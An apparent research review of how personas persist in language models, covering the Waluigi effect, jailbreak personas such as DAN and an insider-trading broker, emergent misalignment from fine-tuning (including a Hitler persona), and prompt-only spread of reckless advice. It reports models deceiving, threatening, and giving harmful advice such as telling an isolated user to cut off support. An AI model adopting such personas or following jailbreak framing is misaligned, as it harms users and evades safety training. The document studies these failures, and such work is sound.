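The best-known claim about persistence is the *Waluigi effect*, a 2023 conjecture named after Luigi's wicked double in Nintendo's games. The conjecture is that training or prompting a model to play a well-behaved character also makes the opposite character easy to bring out, and that the opposite character tends to stay once it appears.

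The argument for the first part is that most of the information in a character description specifies which traits matter. Once a prompt has described an honest, polite assistant that follows the rules, reversing those traits takes very little extra information. Models also learn from fiction to expect the reversal, because a rule introduced early in a novel is usually broken by the end.

The argument for the second part is that a polite character is always polite, but a secretly rebellious one is also polite some of the time. One rude reply therefore rules out the polite character for good, but no number of polite replies can rule out the rebellious one. Supporters pointed to early conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and didn't turn friendly again.

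The main objection is that polite replies still count as evidence against the rebel, even if they never rule it out. Suppose that the loyal character is always polite, the rebel is polite half the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. After $n$ polite replies, the probability that the rebel is speaking is

$$P(\text{rebel} \mid n \text{ polite replies}) = \frac{0.5^n}{1 + 0.5^n}.$$

If the first three replies are polite, the chance that the rebel is present falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and then 1/9. However long the conversation lasts, the chance of ever seeing a rude reply is at most 50%, the chance that the rebel was there from the beginning.

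Defenders answered that a model can only read a limited amount of text. Old replies eventually fall outside that limit, so the probability stops falling at some small value, and a long enough conversation will eventually produce the rude reply. That seems right, but the rude reply will eventually fall outside the limit too, so the polite character should also be able to come back. The conjecture's author accepted in discussion that the original argument was sloppy and that the change isn't inevitable.

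Two rates make the disagreement clearer. Let $a$ be the chance per turn that the assistant gives way to the bad character and $b$ the chance per turn that it returns. If both stay constant, the bad character speaks in a share

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

of turns in the long run. The conjecture amounts to saying that $b$ is close to zero, in which case the share approaches 1 even when $a$ is tiny. If $a$ is 1% and $b$ is 20%, the share is just under 5%.

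A collection of conversations that went wrong is weak evidence about $b$, particularly if the users weren't trying to bring the assistant back. In informal tests at the time, a jailbroken ChatGPT answered one harmful request and then behaved normally again, and Bing sometimes recovered too. A measurement that doesn't depend on politeness helps here, because a defender could say that the rebel was only pretending to behave, and no conversation could count against the claim if any polite reply might be a pretence.

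### The next message can bring the assistant back

Lu and colleagues used the assistant axis as such a measurement. They tracked Qwen 3 32B's position on it through the conversation in which the model played an insider-trading broker, this time without capping.

The reading started far from the assistant and fell further when the user asked about the broker's background. It rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and after enough of these requests it reached the assistant's normal range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

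So the broker could fade without anyone telling Qwen to drop the role, which is evidence against a return rate of zero, though from only one conversation. But Qwen still answered the passport question in the other half of the runs, when its reading on the axis looked like the assistant's. Part of the broker may have survived in a form the axis doesn't measure, or the earlier harmful answers may have made another one more likely.

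Across 15,000 user messages in simulated conversations, the meaning of the latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position.

The 10% is hard to interpret. If successive messages were unrelated and nothing else carried over between turns, the latest message would explain half as much of the change in position as of the position itself, or about 27% to 39%. We would expect a lower figure if each message resembled the one before, since the messages would then do little to move the position. But in that case the latest message also carries information about the earlier conversation, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The regression can't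 show how much of the character the model would carry into an unrelated message. A better test would be to send the same message at the end of many different conversations.

Models can also stay away from the assistant character for a long time. In simulated therapy sessions and discussions about AI consciousness, all three models drifted away from it over conversations of up to 15 turns, without a jailbreak. In one of these conversations, Qwen stayed far from the assistant character while the user kept insisting that it was more than a pattern matcher. The drift seems to last while the user's messages support it.

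This means there may be no single return rate to measure. A researcher who tests Marta's persistence with how-to questions will probably find less persistence than one who chats with her about her childhood. Both would need to report which questions they used.

### When the persona leaves the prompt but stays in the history

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a different, accidental test of whether a character lasts. "Paul" was an always-on personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Between conversations, the software sent it automated "heartbeat" messages telling it to check for things to do. After a series of these, the agent stopped answering as Paul and referred to Paul as someone else.

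The persona failed because a software fault left Paul's description out of the system prompt on every turn after the first. The model could still read the whole conversation, including its own replies as Paul. The repetitive messages had seemed to displace the persona gradually, but 46 attempts to reproduce this with the persona in place produced no failures.

Fraile Navarro ran an experiment on the fault. A session failed if the model treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that a person was writing to it through a chat service, or gave the stock reply meant for heartbeats.

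| Paul's description in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | A conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul | Treated Paul as someone else in 0 of 20 sessions |

One heartbeat was enough to make all ten sessions fail, and 15 had no greater effect. Putting the description back restored Paul. So the history could maintain the character for a while, but the system prompt maintained it much more reliably.

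Some failures were hidden. When the user contradicted the agent, 13 of the 37 failed sessions went back to ordinary conversation. Fraile Navarro then asked recovered agents, including some from a larger repeat of the experiment, who they were. Only 1 of 18 answered primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose description had stayed in place. He refined the categories for these answers after the coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both Paul and Claude, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

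In another version, the test message didn't use Paul's name. None of the ten agents treated Paul as someone else, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked. Someone who read only their other replies would have thought they were still in character as Paul.

Paul was a friendly character, and nobody asked him for anything forbidden. The study also covers only one model in one software set-up, and the conversation with a person differed from the heartbeats in form and content. The software's long system prompt stayed in place throughout, so something else in it may have encouraged the model to answer as Claude.

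When a jailbreak character's description is in the user's first message, as with Qwen's broker, it stays in the history word for word, so the character should be harder to lose than Paul was. But the description lacks the priority that models usually give to a system prompt.

### How many decisions belong to the character?

A character whose description stays in the prompt can keep its identity without determining most of the model's choices. Zhang and colleagues ran simulated stories that lasted a median of 18 rounds. The characters' interview scores typically didn't change, but the personas determined only a minority of the choices.

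The removal test also shows how often the persona determined the action when the model without it would have acted outside the range the persona supported. With GPT-5.5, this conflict arose in about 26 of every 100 decisions, and the persona determined the action in about 17 of those 26, or 65%. Across five of the models, the persona determined the action in 54% to 68% of such conflicts.

The sixth model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, followed the persona in only 36% of the cases where the persona's choice differed from the model's usual one. Gemini also had fewer such cases, about 19 in every 100 decisions, because its usual choices were closer to the personas'. The persona therefore determined about 7 decisions in 100.

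When a persona called for crossing a line by force, threat, theft or deception, the six models did so 80% of the time overall. In the same situations without the persona, they did so 66% of the time. The 80% alone is therefore a poor measure of what the persona contributed, just as a jailbreak's success rate is a poor measure of the jailbreak's effect without a control.

The removal test may still underestimate the character's influence. It removes the persona for one decision but keeps the story so far, including everything the character did with the persona in place. Paul's case suggests that such a history can sometimes sustain a character by itself, so Marta might still influence a choice that the test counts as the model's own.

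Replays of whole stories without personas support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 at first inferred what a character was like from the world and the earlier scenes, but it resembled the persona less as the story went on. A stricter test would remove the persona several turns before the decision, so that fewer of the recent turns were written in character.

### Compliance without a bad character

Most of the evidence on whether a character spreads comes from fine-tuned models, especially emergently misaligned ones. One way to test whether emergent misalignment is the same as a willingness to answer forbidden requests is to take a model that has this willingness and check whether it also shows the bad character.

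Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that developers had trained to answer every query, using data with the refusals filtered out. They gave it 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It scored 7% for misalignment. The misaligned answers all fell in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general malice. Its willingness to answer would therefore be a very poor guide to whether a villainous character controlled it.

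Fine-tuning the same model on incorrect advice did make it broadly misaligned, about as much as the same fine-tuning did to GPT-4o with ordinary safety training. So in these experiments, removing refusals neither produced the bad character nor made it easier to produce. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, the versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned.

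After the reasoning models were trained with rewards for bad advice, personas other than ChatGPT appeared more often in their written reasoning, including DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a famous jailbreak. This is also a hint that a character was involved.

Even a character trained into the weights may not last. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

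### Bad behaviour without much change in refusals

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide evidence in the other direction. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside the subject of the training. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they calculated the shift as

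$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, because it is half of the possible increase from the starting rate to the worst possible rate. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. "Weapons" means help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, which is close to what many jailbreaks are used to get.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift for weapons | Change in refusal rate |
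|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.176 | −6.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.080 | −4.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.036 | −2.8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.035 | +2.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.024 | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.053 | −1.6 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.000 | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0 points |

Refusals hardly changed, and in two Gemma models they rose while the models' general behaviour got considerably worse. Someone who tested only requests about weapons would also have missed most of the change in Llama, whose shift was 0.446 for deception but only 0.080 for weapons.

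The refusal column doesn't capture every change in behavior. An average over 13 datasets can hide rises and falls that cancel out, and a model that already rarely refused can't refuse much less. A harmful answer can also replace a safe answer that wasn't a refusal. Ministral's shift for dangerous content in general was 0.643, so it became more willing to give some kinds of harmful answer. It also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, which may account for part of its score.

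A single misalignment rate has some of the same problems as a single success rate. Most earlier studies report one figure from eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found that this figure tracked the overall amount of change well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but often did not show which behaviours had changed. The eight models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on these questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

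A trained character can also spread unevenly. Su and colleagues fine-tuned models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, using data from one subject, and tested them on others, including health and car maintenance. All three characters carried over, but the evil one did so much more weakly than the other two.

The name a model gives itself is an even less reliable sign. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to adopt Hitler's persona. With no system prompt, they claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to standard questions 11% of the time. They claimed to be Hitler 69% of the time when instructed to be funny when role-playing, and never when instructed to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3% to 19% across the system prompts, with no clear pattern.

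### Can a prompt alone make bad behaviour spread?

These fine-tuning results don't show what a jailbreak prompt can do. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for spread without changing the weights. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports in the prompt, either as examples of how the assistant had answered or as documents to consult, and then asked 64 other questions, most of them on different subjects.

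The examples led Gemini 3.1 Pro to give bad answers about 30 percentage points more often than the documents did, for both subjects. The documents almost never had an effect. The gap was about the same when the researchers dropped every question close to the subject of the advice. In one case, the model recommended that a user who felt isolated after moving abroad cut off their social support to force themselves to adapt.

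The result depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. Explicitly asking the model to keep the attitude and decision rule of the financial documents raised the rate of bad answers from 0% to 68%. The same request with safe documents produced no bad answers. An explicit description of a persona could also replace the examples, which is the closest this study comes to a seeded character.

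Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern. If a prompt tells the model to be reckless about everything, reckless answers to unrelated questions show only that it followed the instruction. The examples without an explicit request are better evidence that bad behaviour can spread by itself, although their layout also encouraged the model to continue in the same way.

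The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1, and the researchers found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Gemini, with the financial advice, it was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as refusals increased. A system message that labelled the advice as untrusted evidence eliminated the effect in their tests, even when the prompt asked the model to continue the advice.

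The closest test for named characters is Lu and colleagues' comparison of roles, in which *demon* led to more harmful answers than *angel*. The role prompts hadn't asked for anything harmful, so part of the character spread to a new request. But the role stayed in the system prompt. Lu and colleagues also scored only the answers to harmful questions, so we don't know whether a model playing the demon would have given different advice to someone who had just moved abroad.
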